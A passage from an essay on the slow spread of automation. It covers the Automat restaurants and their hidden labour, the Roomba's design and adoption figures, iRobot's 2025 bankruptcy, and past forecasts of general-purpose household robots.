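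Contemporaries blamed Harcombe's failure on unreliable machinery and on customers who paid with slugs, worthless metal discs the size of a coin. Whitaker also suggests a poor location, which is a better explanation. Horn & Hardart opened in Times Square in July 1912, near a subway station that 200,000 people used each day, and prospered. Slugs cannot have been decisive, because New Yorkers fed 219,000 of them to Horn & Hardart's machines in 1935 alone. Even if each slug cost the company a nickel, the loss was about $11,000, and its New York business reported a net income of $1.72 million for 1938.

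The Automat spread quickly by the measure that Gross and colleagues applied to 13 other technologies, the time from first prototype to a fifth of peak use. New York and Philadelphia had nearly 50 Automats by 1918, and Horn & Hardart had 81 restaurants in the two cities in 1954, close to its peak. The Automat had therefore passed half of its later American total 23 years after the zoo buffet, while the median technology in their sample took 32 years to reach a fifth of peak use. This comparison slightly overstates the Automat's speed, because it starts from a public opening rather than a prototype. Still, the case is poor evidence that a working machine has to wait decades for its first real customers.

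### Buying a plate of food

The simplest German machines sold cold food. *A German Institution* describes sandwiches on small plates, stacked in columns behind glass. A ten-pfennig coin released a lever that let the shelves move down by one, bringing the lowest plate to an opening where the customer took it. Anybody could see through the glass when a column was empty.

To buy a drink, the customer took a cup or glass from a shelf, put it under a spout, paid ten pfennigs and turned a handle, and the machine poured a measured amount. Every drink cost the same, so the owners varied the amount, giving less of a better wine.

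Workers still cooked the hot food. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, the windows of the first Philadelphia machine held only samples. A customer paid and waited while a worker in the basement cooked the dish and cranked it up in a dumbwaiter. New York's first Automat had a similar arrangement, according to a 1903 *Scientific American* article excerpted by Food Reference. Customers bought food on the upper floor, and cooks in the basement sent it up in small elevators.

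Horn & Hardart's later machines cut out the wait by putting finished dishes behind the glass. A purchase in one of its restaurants went like this, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Meet Me at the Automat* and 99% Invisible:

1. The customer exchanged notes or larger coins for nickels at a glass booth. The women who worked there wore rubber tips on their fingers, and people called them "nickel throwers".
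2. The customer walked along a wall of small glass doors, chose a dish and dropped the right number of nickels into the slot beside it.
3. The customer turned a knob. The compartment revolved into place, and its glass door opened.
4. The customer took the plate to any free table.
5. A worker behind the wall put another sandwich or slice of pie in the empty compartment.

The fifth step was out of sight, so a visitor could easily come away thinking that the machine had supplied the meal.

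### Automating a transaction and automating a job

The Automat automated a *transaction*, the exchange of a coin for a plate of food. Automating the *job* of running a restaurant would have required machines to do all the work that somebody would otherwise have to do to get the same result. People still bought the ingredients, cooked, filled the display, cleared tables and washed up.

Even the waiter's job disappeared only in part. The windows made ordering unnecessary and the slot collected the money, but customers had to carry their own plates and staff still cleared the tables. Cashiers no longer had to add up bills, but the company needed "nickel throwers" to supply the coins that the machines accepted. In Germany, most Automats also offered special dishes, served by waiters who expected tips.

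Inventors of automatic restaurants had wanted most to get rid of the waiter. Restaurant-ing through history's *Automation, part I* (2015) traces the idea to a dislike of servers and tipping, and cites an 1885 *New York Times* story about a proposed restaurant in which an overhead railway would bring the food. The Automat achieved that narrower aim, but removing waiters did not necessarily mean that a restaurant would need few employees.

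Horn & Hardart's automats relied on many workers. A central kitchen in each city, which took up a whole block in New York, cooked for all the restaurants there. Staff followed a rule book that covered nearly 400 menu items and specified where the food should sit on the plate. They wrote the time on a card when they brewed coffee and threw out whatever remained after 20 minutes. Behind the windows, scores of workers refilled compartments and washed dishes.

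The low prices depended on low wages as well as machines and large kitchens. According to the Landmarks Preservation Commission, the company paid below union scale, introduced the 40-hour week only in 1947 and resisted unions until the 1960s. Its New York employees went on strike from August to December 1937. In 1952 Automat workers complained that they earned less than cafeteria workers, who did much the same work in front of customers. The company employed Black workers mostly as chefs and did not let customers see them serving food or filling the machines.

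Horn & Hardart, the world's most successful automatic restaurant chain, also reduced the machines' share of the work as it grew. In 1922 it introduced a combined Automat and cafeteria, with hot food at steam tables, and phased out the restaurants that had only machines. The chain reached its peak three decades later. In the Automat that Americans remember from the 1940s and 1950s, customers could get a slice of pie from a window, but they collected much of their hot food at a counter.

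### A giant in two cities

At that peak, in the 1950s, the company's restaurants sold more than 90 million cups of coffee a year. The New York and Philadelphia companies had combined sales of $71.7 million in 1953. With 800,000 customers a day, that comes to about 25 cents, or five nickels, each. The sales figure includes the company's packaged-food shops, so the average restaurant bill may have been somewhat different.

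New York and Philadelphia had about ten million residents at the time, so Horn & Hardart served the equivalent of one in twelve of them daily. The actual share of residents was lower, because some customers came from outside the two cities and some ate there more than once a day. Even one in twelve is far below half of the people who could have used an Automat, and it was the highest figure the technology reached anywhere in America.

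Outside those cities, American Automats mostly failed. A separate company ran several in Boston from 1917 until about 1922. Horn & Hardart had at least seven restaurants in Chicago in the 1920s and closed them all by 1930. On a visit there, Horn had complained of weak coffee and a very bad lemon meringue. A firm with two automatic restaurants in Washington went bankrupt in 1926 after a couple of years. One of the few exceptions was Hall's Mechanafe in Boise, Idaho, which opened in 1929 with food cabinets on a conveyor belt and lasted much longer than most.

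The automatic restaurant never became established in most places where people tried it. A history that follows only Horn & Hardart leaves out these failures and makes the automat look like a sound idea that eventually went out of date.

### Why people stopped using it

Automats declined first in Germany. yumda's *Sandwiches from decorated machines* (2025), a summary of a history by Alwin Cubasch, says that the decline began as early as 1905 and that most branches disappeared after the First World War. That seems to contradict the 1912 article, which describes Automats flourishing across Germany. Both could be right, since a visitor could see full tables without knowing whether the business was profitable. A few Automats outlived the war. Deutsches Historisches Museum's *Automatenrestaurant in der Berliner Friedrichstrasse* is a photograph, taken between 1918 and 1933, of one in central Berlin.

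In America, Horn & Hardart's earnings peaked in 1958. Philadelphia's original Automat closed in 1969, leaving ten in Philadelphia and New York. That year the company's new president conceded that Automats "are not really automatic." The last of the original Horn & Hardart restaurants around Philadelphia closed in 1990, and the last New York Automat, on East 42nd Street, closed in 1991.

Writers on the American chain usually give some mixture of five explanations for its decline.

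If a machine accepts only nickels, its owner cannot raise a five-cent price by one cent. Horn & Hardart charged a nickel for coffee from 1912 to 1950, while American consumer prices more than doubled, and then had to double the price in one step. Its earnings still peaked eight years later. According to WTTW's *The Automat*, cashiers later gave out tokens, which avoided the problem because they could be worth more than a nickel. Coin pricing probably reduced profits for years without being the main reason that customers left.

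**Hamburger chains.** McDonald's and its rivals had lower labour and food costs than the Automat, as Smithsonian magazine points out, and the timing of their growth fits the Automat's steep decline in the 1960s and 1970s. They employed people to take orders and money at the counter, work that the Automat's machines had taken over, and saved labour in the kitchen by selling a short menu. Their success is hard to reconcile with the view that the Automat failed because it was ahead of its time.

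As families left the city, Automats lost their evening and weekend trade. 99% Invisible describes a business that had served three meals a day, seven days a week, and came to depend on weekday lunches. The company still had to pay for rent and the central kitchen. Food sold more slowly and sat longer behind the glass, so its quality suffered. People with more money also wanted nicer meals when they ate out. The Automats had done better in the Depression, when Horn & Hardart never had a loss-making year.

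In the 1970s, managers realised that the company's sites were worth more than its restaurants, and they turned many of the restaurants into Burger Kings. The value of the sites explains why particular Automats closed when they did, but not why a hamburger franchise could earn more on the same corner.

**Labour costs.** Food+City's *Special Dispensation* lists rising wages, along with food prices and the move to the suburbs, among the pressures on Automats after the Second World War. An Automat was more vulnerable to higher wages than it looked, because its machines had replaced only a small part of its workforce.

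Suburbs and hamburger chains can explain much of what happened to the Automats in New York and Philadelphia after 1958, but not what happened in Berlin in 1905, Boston in 1922 or Chicago in 1930. The German Automats, like the later American ones, relied on hidden labour. According to yumda, workers had to fill and maintain the German machines around the clock, costs were high and profits were often low. The German Automats also faced strong competition from Aschinger, a chain of cheap restaurants. In Chicago, customers preferred ordinary cafeterias, which offer nearly the same food at nearly the same speed without a wall of coin machines.

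Novelty probably hid this weakness at first. Cubasch describes Berliners going to Automats partly for the electric lighting and table telephones, which they did not have at home. Whitaker finds that most attempts to automate restaurant service failed once the novelty wore off. Horn & Hardart lasted because people came back for the coffee and pies. Lorraine Diehl, who co-wrote a history of the chain, told 99% Invisible that the machinery was "just this glorious gimmick".

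The Automat worked and millions of people liked it, but it never became the normal way to serve a meal, probably because the machines saved too little labour to pay for themselves except in a very busy restaurant. Horn & Hardart had such restaurants for half a century and then lost the crowds. This explanation fits both the early and the late failures, but it is an inference from where and when Automats closed, not from a comparison of their accounts with a cafeteria's.

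### Automatic restaurants since 1991

The Automat survived in the Netherlands, where FEBO and other chains sell croquettes, hamburgers and frikandellen (fried sausages) from heated compartments in a wall. Staff in a kitchen behind the wall cook the snacks and load the compartments. The food is easy to eat while walking, so a branch does not need dining rooms, and it offers a short menu rather than the 400 dishes that Horn & Hardart served in its dining rooms.

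American entrepreneurs have tried to revive the idea several times since 2006. Some automated the sale, as the original Automat did, while others automated part of the cooking.

| Business | What machines did | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch wall automats | Took payment and released a hot snack | Cooked and loaded the snacks | Still in business |
| Bamn!, New York, 2006 | Took payment and released a hot snack | Cooked and loaded the snacks | Closed in 2009 |
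| Eatsa, San Francisco, 2015 | Took orders and payment, and released the meal | Prepared the food and filled the compartments | All restaurants closed by 2019 |
| Zume, California, 2016 | Pressed dough, spread sauce and moved pizzas into ovens | Added toppings and delivered | Stopped making pizza in 2020; company closed in 2023 |
| Spyce, Boston, 2018 | Measured out ingredients and cooked them in heated drums | Prepared ingredients and added garnishes | The salad chain Sweetgreen bought it in 2021 |
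| Creator, San Francisco, 2018 | Cooked and assembled hamburgers | Took orders and served the food | Restaurant later closed |

Eatsa was the closest to Horn & Hardart. Customers ordered quinoa bowls on a tablet and collected them from a glass compartment that lit up with their name. The glass went dark for a moment so that customers would not see the worker putting the food in. Eatsa opened six restaurants in California, New York and Washington. After they closed, the company changed its name to Brightloom and sold its ordering technology to other restaurants.

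Creator automated the cooking instead of the service. When 99% Invisible visited, employees greeted customers, took their orders and handed over the food, while a machine in a clear case made each hamburger in under five minutes. About 40 engineers worked in the office next door. A restaurant that needs that many engineers has not yet shown that it can save on wages, although a company with hundreds of identical machines could spread the engineers' wages across them.

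Spyce has come closest to that scale. Sweetgreen closed Spyce's restaurants and had Spyce's engineers develop the Infinite Kitchen, a conveyor that carries bowls beneath dispensers of salad ingredients. It began installing the system in its restaurants in 2023. Employees still chop and cook ingredients, refill the dispensers and finish the bowls. In November 2025 Sweetgreen agreed to sell the Spyce business to Wonder, a food-delivery company, while continuing to use the machines.

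The part of the Automat that takes the order and the money has spread furthest. Customers at McDonald's now commonly order and pay at a screen, and a person then hands them the food. Sielaff's name also survives in the trade. *A high level of engineering combined with a modern lifestyle*, a page from Sielaff, a German manufacturer that says it dates from 1886, advertises drinks machines for offices and machines that take back empty bottles.

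## The Roomba: from a 1989 prototype to a mass product

Roomba owners still had to do nearly all of their housework, just as people still cooked the food served at the Automat. The first model swept floors, could not recharge itself and cost $199. iRobot, the Massachusetts company that made it, sold more than 1.5 million Roombas in less than four years. But most homes still have no robot vacuum. About 15 percent of Americans owned one in 2025, and 33 percent of Germans used one in 2026.

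### From a forecast to a product

Joe Jones, who designed the Roomba with his colleague Paul Sandin, joined the Artificial Intelligence Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1980s. He told his friends that robots would be everywhere, doing all sorts of jobs, in three to five years. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones (2020) admits that he was wrong. Throughout the 1980s and 1990s, he read news stories about big companies that had demonstrated a household robot and planned to sell it the following year, but the robots never reached the shops.

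Companies had been giving such demonstrations since the 1950s. Whirlpool's "Miracle Kitchen" of that decade included a floor-scrubbing "mechanical maid", which glides around a dining table in a promotional film. According to Black Gate's *Before Roomba*, an operator out of view steered the machine by remote control because the engineers never got it to work by itself. In 1993 Frank Jenkins, a consultant, built a prototype that carried a small hand-held vacuum and could find its own charger, but it never went on sale.

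Jones built his first attempt, the Rug Warrior, in 1989. It had bump sensors and a sweeping mechanism made from a bottle brush. At a demonstration it picked up simulated dirt, but it was not robust enough to clean his apartment.

The Swedish appliance maker Electrolux got to market first. It showed a prototype of its Trilobite on a BBC science programme in 1997 and began selling the robot in 2001. By the end of that year it had sold 5,000 in Sweden at €1,400 each, or about $1,250 at the time, according to Jurkat's short history for the International Federation of Robotics, *2.1 million domestic floor cleaning robots sold in 2023*. The Trilobite detected obstacles with ultrasound. Its second version also stored a map of the room and could return to its charger, then resume cleaning where it had stopped. Some owners complained that it stayed too far from the walls and got through filters quickly,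 but Black Gate thinks the price kept it out of most homes.

Nobody knew how large the market would be. In 2002 the federation forecast that makers would sell between 25,000 and several million robot vacuums from 2003 to 2006.

In the summer of 1999, Jones and Sandin proposed an inexpensive floor cleaner to their managers at iRobot. They called it DustPuppy, hoping customers would forgive an occasional mess. The company gave them $10,000 and two weeks, and they produced a crude robot that moved a brush around the floor and mostly didn't get stuck. Three years later, in September 2002, iRobot launched the cleaner as the Roomba.

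Much of that effort went into lowering the price. According to *iRobot Roomba*, a magazine review of the new machine (Garfinkel, 2002), people who met Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, used to joke that he should build a robot to clean their floors. He would answer that they could have one tomorrow for $10,000.

The Roomba launched thirteen years after the Rug Warrior prototype and three years after DustPuppy. Kohli and colleagues' average incubation time for household products, 8.3 years, falls between the two. DustPuppy is the better starting point for a comparison with their figures, since the Rug Warrior was hardly a finished invention. But someone who saw the Rug Warrior demonstrated in 1989 would have waited thirteen years to buy a Roomba.

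### Cleaning on a few watts

An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts from the wall. Jones estimates that this would drain the battery of a Roomba-sized robot in about a minute. A larger battery would have made the robot too big to fit under furniture and might have made it too expensive to sell.

Jones and Sandin instead borrowed from the carpet sweeper, which Melville Bissell patented in 1876. Its rotating brush knocks dirt into a bin without suction and uses so little energy that a person can push one without sweating. A sweeper cleans more slowly than a vacuum and does not reach as deep into a carpet. A robot can make up for this by taking longer and, if it runs every day, by picking up surface dirt before people tread it in. The first Roomba ran for up to 90 minutes on a charge. If 1,400 watts would have emptied its battery in one minute, the whole robot must have used only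 about 16 watts.

A few months before the launch, iRobot showed a prototype to a focus group. People liked the robot, and it picked up the test dirt well. But when the facilitator mentioned that it had a carpet sweeper and no vacuum, they halved the price they would pay. Jones blames decades of advertising that had taught people to judge a cleaner by its electrical power.

The project manager decided that the robot must have a vacuum, "even if it does nothing." Jones estimated that the battery could spare three watts, less than a four-hundredth of what an ordinary vacuum uses. He used the insides of an old heat gun, some cardboard and packing tape to build a vacuum with a very narrow inlet. It picked up some dirt while using very little power, because air rushed in as fast as it does in a full-sized machine but in a tiny volume.

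This account is the inventor's recollection, eighteen years later, of one focus group, so the exact size of the price cut may not be reliable. It does illustrate a cause of delay unrelated to whether a machine works. The people in the group had just watched the robot clean, but they still valued it by how much it resembled the appliance they already owned.

About two weeks before iRobot had to freeze the design so that a factory could cut the moulds, the engineers found a worse problem when the latest prototype failed to pick up test dirt. Jones spread crushed Cheerios on a glass table and watched the brush from underneath. The bristles flung the dirt into a chaotic cloud, and some of it bounced back onto the floor. He had thought they carried it neatly to the bin. The engineers had spent almost three years building prototypes that seemed to clean, without understanding how they did it. Extending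 the cover behind the brush gave the robot a second chance to pick up the pieces that bounced back, and iRobot met its deadline with a day or two to spare.

### Driving without a map

A floor-cleaning robot has to avoid getting stuck, and it has to reach every part of the floor.

The Roomba's shape solved much of the first problem. It is round, with its two drive wheels on the diameter, so it can always turn on the spot, away from an obstacle. A square robot in a tight corner may have no room to turn. Black Gate accuses iRobot of copying the Trilobite, which was also round. Since Jones gives a good mechanical reason for the shape, the two companies may well have arrived at it separately.

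Reaching the whole floor was harder. A person vacuums in rows, and people advised Jones to program the robot to record where it had been, which would have required it to measure its position. Jones compares doing this without such measurements to walking in a large circle with your eyes shut and trying to finish where you started. Around 2000, sensors that could track the robot's position would have added more than $1,000 to its cost, five times the Roomba's launch price.

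So Jones had the robot drive around without tracking its position. He programmed it as a set of simple behaviours, and a minimal version needs only two:

- *Cruise* sends the motors a constant command to drive forward, whatever the sensors detect.
- *Escape* sends no command until the robot hits something and a switch in the front bumper closes. If the left switch closes, Escape tells the motors to spin the robot to the right. If the right switch closes, it tells them to spin left, and if both close it picks a side arbitrarily.

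During a collision, Cruise and Escape issue conflicting motor commands. A piece of code called an *arbiter* passes on only Escape's, which have the higher priority. Once the robot has turned far enough to free the bumper, Escape stops sending commands and Cruise drives the robot forward in a new direction. As this cycle repeats, the robot's random paths cover most of the floor over time.

The Roomba that went on sale had more behaviours than this. It began with a widening spiral, which iRobot had first developed for a mine-clearing robot, and it sometimes followed the walls. Infrared sensors detected the edges of stairs. The owner set how long the robot ran by pressing a button marked S, M or L for the size of the room.

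Random driving is inefficient, and a little probability shows by roughly how much. Suppose that a robot's path is perfectly random and that it has driven far enough to sweep an area n times the size of the floor. The share of the floor it has missed is about:

e^(−n), where e ≈ 2.718

The robot has missed about 37 percent of the floor when n is 1, 14 percent when n is 2 and 5 percent when n is 3. A robot that drove in perfect rows could finish the floor at n = 1, so random driving takes about three times as long to clean 95 percent of it. The Roomba's path was not perfectly random, and furniture complicates any real room, but the trade was clearly good because iRobot avoided over $1,000 of sensors by making the robot drive longer, and the owner did not have to stand behind it.

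Garfinkel found that the Roomba did a very good job in practice, although nothing guaranteed that it would cover a whole floor. In his bedroom it drove straight under the bed and swept up an inch of dust that his professional cleaner had missed for more than six months.

### Jones's three principles

Jones draws three principles from the Roomba. First, a robot should do something people want done. Jones recalls asking designers what their robots did, and says the answer "Everything!" meant the same as "Nothing." Second, a robot should use established technology, because a product that depends on unfinished research may never ship. Third, it should cost no more than the existing ways of doing the job.

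The Roomba fits all three. Its parts were ordinary, and Helen Greiner, an iRobot co-founder, said in MIT Technology Review's *Will Home Robots Ever Clean Up?* that it cost about the same as a vacuum cleaner, whereas earlier robots had cost $1,500 or $2,000. iRobot could have included a remote control, a charging station and a timer in the first model, but left them out to keep the price at $199. It added features like these once customers began asking for them. By 2006 Roombas cost between $150 and $300.

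These principles are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. Jones worked them out from a robot that had succeeded. He also lists eleven robots and robotics companies that had failed by 2020, including the Laundroid, but he doesn't say which principle each of them broke or count the cheap, simple, useful robots that failed anyway. He allows for luck, and says he has described only some of the things that nearly ended the Roomba project.

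The principles help to explain why Jones's 1980s forecast was wrong. He had based it on the many clever prototypes of the time. He now thinks that each successful robot needs a large market, technology that already works, and a method that beats the alternatives. Those conditions rarely occur together, so robots have arrived one task at a time.

### Sales

iRobot's *Form 10-K* (2011), its annual report to investors, puts its sales of home robots over eight years at about 6 million. Farber (2016), in *Robot Vacuums Are on the Rise*, reports more than 14 million Roombas by November 2016, and VentureBeat's *Sweeping changes* gives more than 25 million units by about 2019. These figures do not all count the same thing.

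| Date | Sold so far | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2001 | 5,000 | Trilobites in Sweden |
| 2004 | 570,000 | Robot vacuums of all makes |
| 2006 | More than 1.5 million | Roombas |
| End of 2010 | About 6 million | All iRobot home robots, including floor washers |
| November 2016 | More than 14 million | Roombas |
| About 2019 | More than 25 million | iRobot units |

The Roomba probably took off at an ordinary speed for a household product. If every Roomba sold by 2006, about four years after launch, had gone to a different American home, about 1.3 percent of households would have had one. That is close to the 1.7 percent at which products typically take off. Golder and Tellis found that post-war products took an average of six years to take off.

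In 2016 Angle said that robots made up 20 percent of the world vacuum market, though Farber does not report whether he meant revenue or units sold. Farber also gives the Roomba 70 percent of "the vacuum market", which must mean robot vacuums, since all robots had only 20 percent of the whole market. In TechRadar's *What's stopping robot vacuums from going mainstream?* (2026), an executive at the Chinese maker Dreame concedes that robots still sell less than either stick or upright models.

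Worldwide sales have kept rising. The research firm IDC counted 17.4 million robot vacuums shipped in the first three quarters of 2025, up 18.7 percent on a year earlier (*The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants*, 2025). For the same quarters of 2026 it counted 21.6 million, according to the Chinese news report *IDC：今年前三季度全球家用清洁机器人出货3034.2万台，同比增长18.6%* (IT之家, 2026). IDC calls this an increase of 16.7 percent, which implies about 18.5 million in 2025, so it has evidently revised its earlier count upwards. Manufacturers shipped more robot vacuums in the third quarter of 2026 than all the home robots iRobot sold in its first eight years in the market.

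The robotics federation's figure for 2023 is far smaller, at 2.1 million for the whole year. It must cover many fewer makers than IDC's does, so combining the two in one series would show a false tenfold increase.

Growth was also uneven in 2026. Shipments over the first three quarters rose 53 percent in Western Europe but fell in China, Japan and the United States. For home cleaning robots of all kinds, including lawn mowers and window cleaners, growth slowed to 2.9 percent in the third quarter. Jurkat already calls the market for floor-cleaning robots fully mature, but Liao (2026), in *Roborock sees AI and niche features driving robot vacuum growth*, reports that Roborock, the largest maker, still sees room to expand. Roborock has an obvious interest in saying so, but household surveys show that most homes do not have a floor-cleaning robot.

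### How many homes have one

In May 2025, 15 percent of Americans owned a robot vacuum and 48 percent owned an upright one, according to YouGov's *How Americans use and replace their vacuum cleaners*. Interpret's *Robot vacuum cleaners are still mostly for the early adopter tech crowd* had found 14 percent about four years earlier. American ownership probably grew little, if at all, between the two surveys, though the firms may have asked different questions and YouGov's sample of 1,070 adults gives a margin of error of about two points.

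Robot vacuums are much more common in Germany. In *Smart Home* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,159 people by the trade association Bitkom, 33 percent used one at home, up from 26 percent in 2024. In Bitkom's *Haushaltsroboter erobern das Eigenheim* (2017), only 15 percent had a household robot of any kind.

If widespread use means half of households, the robot vacuum has not reached it in Germany or the United States. If German use kept rising by 3.5 percentage points a year, it would pass half in about 2031, 29 years after the Roomba's launch. This projection is unreliable because adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve rather than a straight line, and the American figures are too uneven to project this way.

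A low share after two decades does not rule out a later surge. At the same age, the microwave oven was in about half as many American homes as the robot vacuum, and nine years later most homes had one. But robot vacuums could also level off early, as separate freezers did. When YouGov asked Americans which type of vacuum they would choose if price did not matter, 28 percent picked an upright and 18 percent picked a robot, hardly more than the share who already own a robot. However, the question allowed only one choice, and many robot owners may also keep an ordinary vacuum for the stairs.

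Half of all households may also be an unfair standard. Households with steep stairs, high thresholds or permanently cluttered floors have little use for a robot vacuum. Excluding them would raise the share that own one, but nobody seems to have counted them. For robot vacuums to be in half of the remaining households, the excluded ones would have to make up about a third of all households in Germany and 70 percent in the United States.

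### Maps, lidar and docks

The biggest change to the robots since 2002 is that many can now track where they are. Some do this with a camera, and others with *lidar*, which measures distances with laser light. A robot with a map can clean in rows instead of revisiting the same patch of carpet at random. Which?'s *Robot vacuum myths busted* adds that owners of most current models can mark no-go zones on the map, set a schedule from a phone and get an alert when the robot is caught on something.

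Mapping was technically feasible in the early 2000s, since the second Trilobite already built a map with ultrasound, but it was too expensive for most buyers. *Roombas*, a student history (Azad, 2025), dates the first Roomba with mapping to 2015, thirteen years after the Roomba's launch.

Owners of the first Roomba also had to empty its small dirt tray after every run. A self-emptying dock moves the dirt into a bag that needs changing much less often, and some docks refill the robot's water tank and wash its mop.

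People have paid more for these improvements. The German industry body gfu reports in *Automated helpers continue to conquer German households* (2025) that unit sales in Germany rose almost 11 percent in 2024 while revenue rose 25 percent. The average price therefore rose about 13 percent. gfu attributes this to better navigation, automatic emptying and stronger suction. IDC's worldwide figures for the third quarter of 2026 imply an average price of about $500 per robot, well above the Roomba's $199 even after inflation.

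Jones's third principle, that people will not pay more to have a robot do a job, looks too strict. It was probably right for a first product, when nobody had seen a household robot work. Buyers who have owned one seem willing to pay extra for a robot that leaves them less to do. Roborock told TechRadar that many of its customers are replacing a simpler model that frustrated them.

### iRobot's bankruptcy

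iRobot did not share in this growth. In 2016 Angle called its lead "easily defensible", and around 2019 VentureBeat reported an estimated 88 percent share of the robot vacuum market. By the first half of 2025, iRobot had 5.8 percent of the world market for home cleaning robots of all kinds and ranked fifth behind four Chinese companies, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Cleaning Robot Makers Make Clean Sweep of Global Top Four Firms*. Even if every robot it shipped was a vacuum, that would have been only about 8 percent of robot vacuums. It held on better at home, with 42 percent of the American market, as Liebergall (2025), in *Roomba bites the dust*, reports.

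iRobot filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) reports that the plan wiped out its shareholders and gave control to its main supplier, Shenzhen Picea Robotics. The company left bankruptcy on 23 January 2026 under Picea's full ownership, according to a statement from iRobot (2026). It kept its Massachusetts headquarters and set up a separate American subsidiary to protect customers' data. Picea, which was also iRobot's lender, has made more than 20 million robot vacuums.

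IDC blames iRobot's fall partly on navigation. The company kept using cameras long after its rivals had adopted lidar, and camera mapping was less consistent in the changing light of real homes. It also kept its prices high while competitors sold better-equipped robots for less. Then new American tariffs and the cost of refinancing its debt added to its troubles, and a planned sale to Amazon fell through. IDC wrote this after the bankruptcy, when anything iRobot had done differently from its successful rivals could look like a mistake, and it does not separate the effect of the technology from that of the debt. The criticism of iRobot's prices is still notable because the company had first succeeded by selling a robot far cheaper than the Trilobite.

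Robot vacuum shipments rose by almost a fifth in 2025, even though the best-known maker was in trouble that December. By then the robot vacuum had many makers and no longer depended on the company that had made it popular. Horn & Hardart's decline had been a fair guide to the decline of the Automat in America, because hardly any other company there ran automatic restaurants.

### What owners still do

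Like the Automat, the Roomba automated part of a job. Its owners still had to prepare the floor and free the robot when it got stuck. Garfinkel found that the first model easily got tangled in power cords, long shoelaces and socks. His review machine picked up his daughter's headband from under her bed and stopped until he turned it over and pulled the headband out.

| Task | First Roomba, 2002 | Advanced models, 2026 |
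|---|---|---|
| Starting a run | Owner pressed a button | Robot follows a schedule |
| Recharging | Owner plugged it in | Robot returns to its dock |
| Emptying dirt | Owner, after every run | Dock, into a bag that the owner changes |
| Clearing cords and socks | Owner | Owner, though some robots can steer around them |
| Cleaning brushes and sensors | Owner | Mostly the owner |
| Freeing a stuck robot | Owner | Owner, often after a phone alert |

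Engineers have mainly automated the predictable chores, such as charging and emptying, while owners still deal with most of the unpredictable ones. TechRadar's reviewer describes robots that can lift themselves over a tall threshold and others that repeatedly ram a French door. A manager at Eufy, another maker, says that old flats and homes with several storeys have been "a nightmare for robots". He also admits that performing well in a demonstration is different from working reliably every day in a messy home.

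This leftover work makes it hard to estimate how much time a robot vacuum saves. gfu assumes it saves up to 104 hours a year, or two hours a week. That seems high for most homes, because 47 percent of the vacuum owners in YouGov's survey said they vacuum at least once a week and only 19 percent do it daily. A household that vacuums once a week would have to spend two hours on it each time to save that much. gfu also does not appear to subtract the time owners spend picking up socks or cutting hair out of the brush.

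Owners put up with this partly because a failed run does little harm. If the robot gets stuck under a sofa while everyone is out, the floor stays dirty until somebody comes home.

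## Robots for general housework: forecasts, demonstrations and sales

By late 2026, several companies were selling general-purpose household robots or taking orders for them. Few of these robots seem to have reached customers' homes, and people were remotely controlling the ones that reporters tested there. Unloading the dishwasher is one of many chores people expect such a robot to do, and one that grips a wine glass too hard can do more harm than a Roomba that gets stuck.

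### Why vacuuming was the easy part

A *bounded task* is one whose objects, movements and end point a designer can settle in advance. Sweeping a floor comes close, because the same brush picks up most kinds of dirt and the first Roomba could stop when its time ran out. A general-purpose robot cannot rely on a single tool or a time limit in this way.

The objects in a home vary far more than its floors do. A laundry basket may hold socks, jeans and a fitted sheet. A shirt never lands in quite the same shape twice, so a robot has to find a collar or a corner before it can start folding.

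A robot also has to use the right amount of force. It will drop a wet glass if it grips too loosely and break it if it grips too tightly, and the two grips can look identical on camera. Chatbots learned from text that people had already written, but MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) points out that no comparable store of data exists on how hard to press on a mop or how to grip a cup.

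It is also harder to tell when a chore is finished. A robot tidying a kitchen has to work out which cartons are rubbish. Whether a shirt with one sleeve hanging out counts as folded depends on its owner's standards.

The Roomba avoided all these difficulties, so its success is weak evidence of when a general-purpose robot will arrive. Makers of robot vacuums have spent two decades improving maps, brushes and docks, which has taught them little about handling objects. Roborock did not start selling a vacuum with a small arm for picking up socks until 2025.

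### What forecasters expected

In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec recalls that experts in the 1950s, impressed by computers' ability to calculate, expected robots to be cleaning floors and mowing lawns within a decade or two. Robot vacuums went on sale more than twenty years after that period ended.

Moravec thought the missing ingredient was computing power, and he estimated how much a robot would need:

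1. The retina, at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement about 10 million times a second. A program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, which makes 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS).
2. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue. Matching it should therefore take very roughly 100 million MIPS.
3. A robot that does simple jobs needs much less. Moravec thought that 10,000 MIPS, which he compared to the brain of a guppy, would guide one reliably through unfamiliar surroundings.

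He expected four generations of "universal robots", with minds like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person. Lizard-like robots would run programs for almost any simple chore but could not adapt to surprises. Mouse-like robots would learn from success and failure, monkey-like robots would rehearse tasks in simulation, and human-like robots would reason abstractly.

In 2003 Moravec expected the lizard-like robots perhaps by 2020, and the other kinds within about 30, 40 and 50 years. The Scientific American text is from 2008 but gives 2010 as the date for the lizard-like robots. That date is probably left over from the essay's first version, which the magazine published in 1999.

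Computers reached the power Moravec forecast on time. By his own account, desktop machines exceeded 10,000 MIPS in 2008, but in 2026 there is still no household robot that can do almost any simple chore. Either he set the computing threshold far too low, or computing power was not the main thing missing. Robots' abilities have also developed in a different order than he expected. Engineers already train robots in simulation, which Moravec associated with his monkey-like generation, but nobody sells a dependable robot of the earlier, lizard-like generation.

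His forecast for robot vacuums was more accurate. His 2008 text describes a future model that maps the home, recharges itself and empties its dirt into a larger container, as advanced models now do.

Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, published "A Robot in Every Home" in January 2007. He compared the robot industry to the computer industry of the 1970s and imagined robotic devices becoming a nearly ubiquitous part of daily life, but he didn't say when this would happen.

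Gates quoted two forecasts with dates. South Korea's information ministry hoped to put a robot in every home by 2013, which did not happen. Japan's robot association expected the personal robot industry to be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025. That figure looks much too high. At $500 each, the robot vacuums that IDC counted in the first three quarters of 2025 would have brought in about $9 billion.

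| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Claim | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Experts Moravec recalls | Robots clean floors and mow lawns within one or two decades | Robot vacuums on sale from 2001 |
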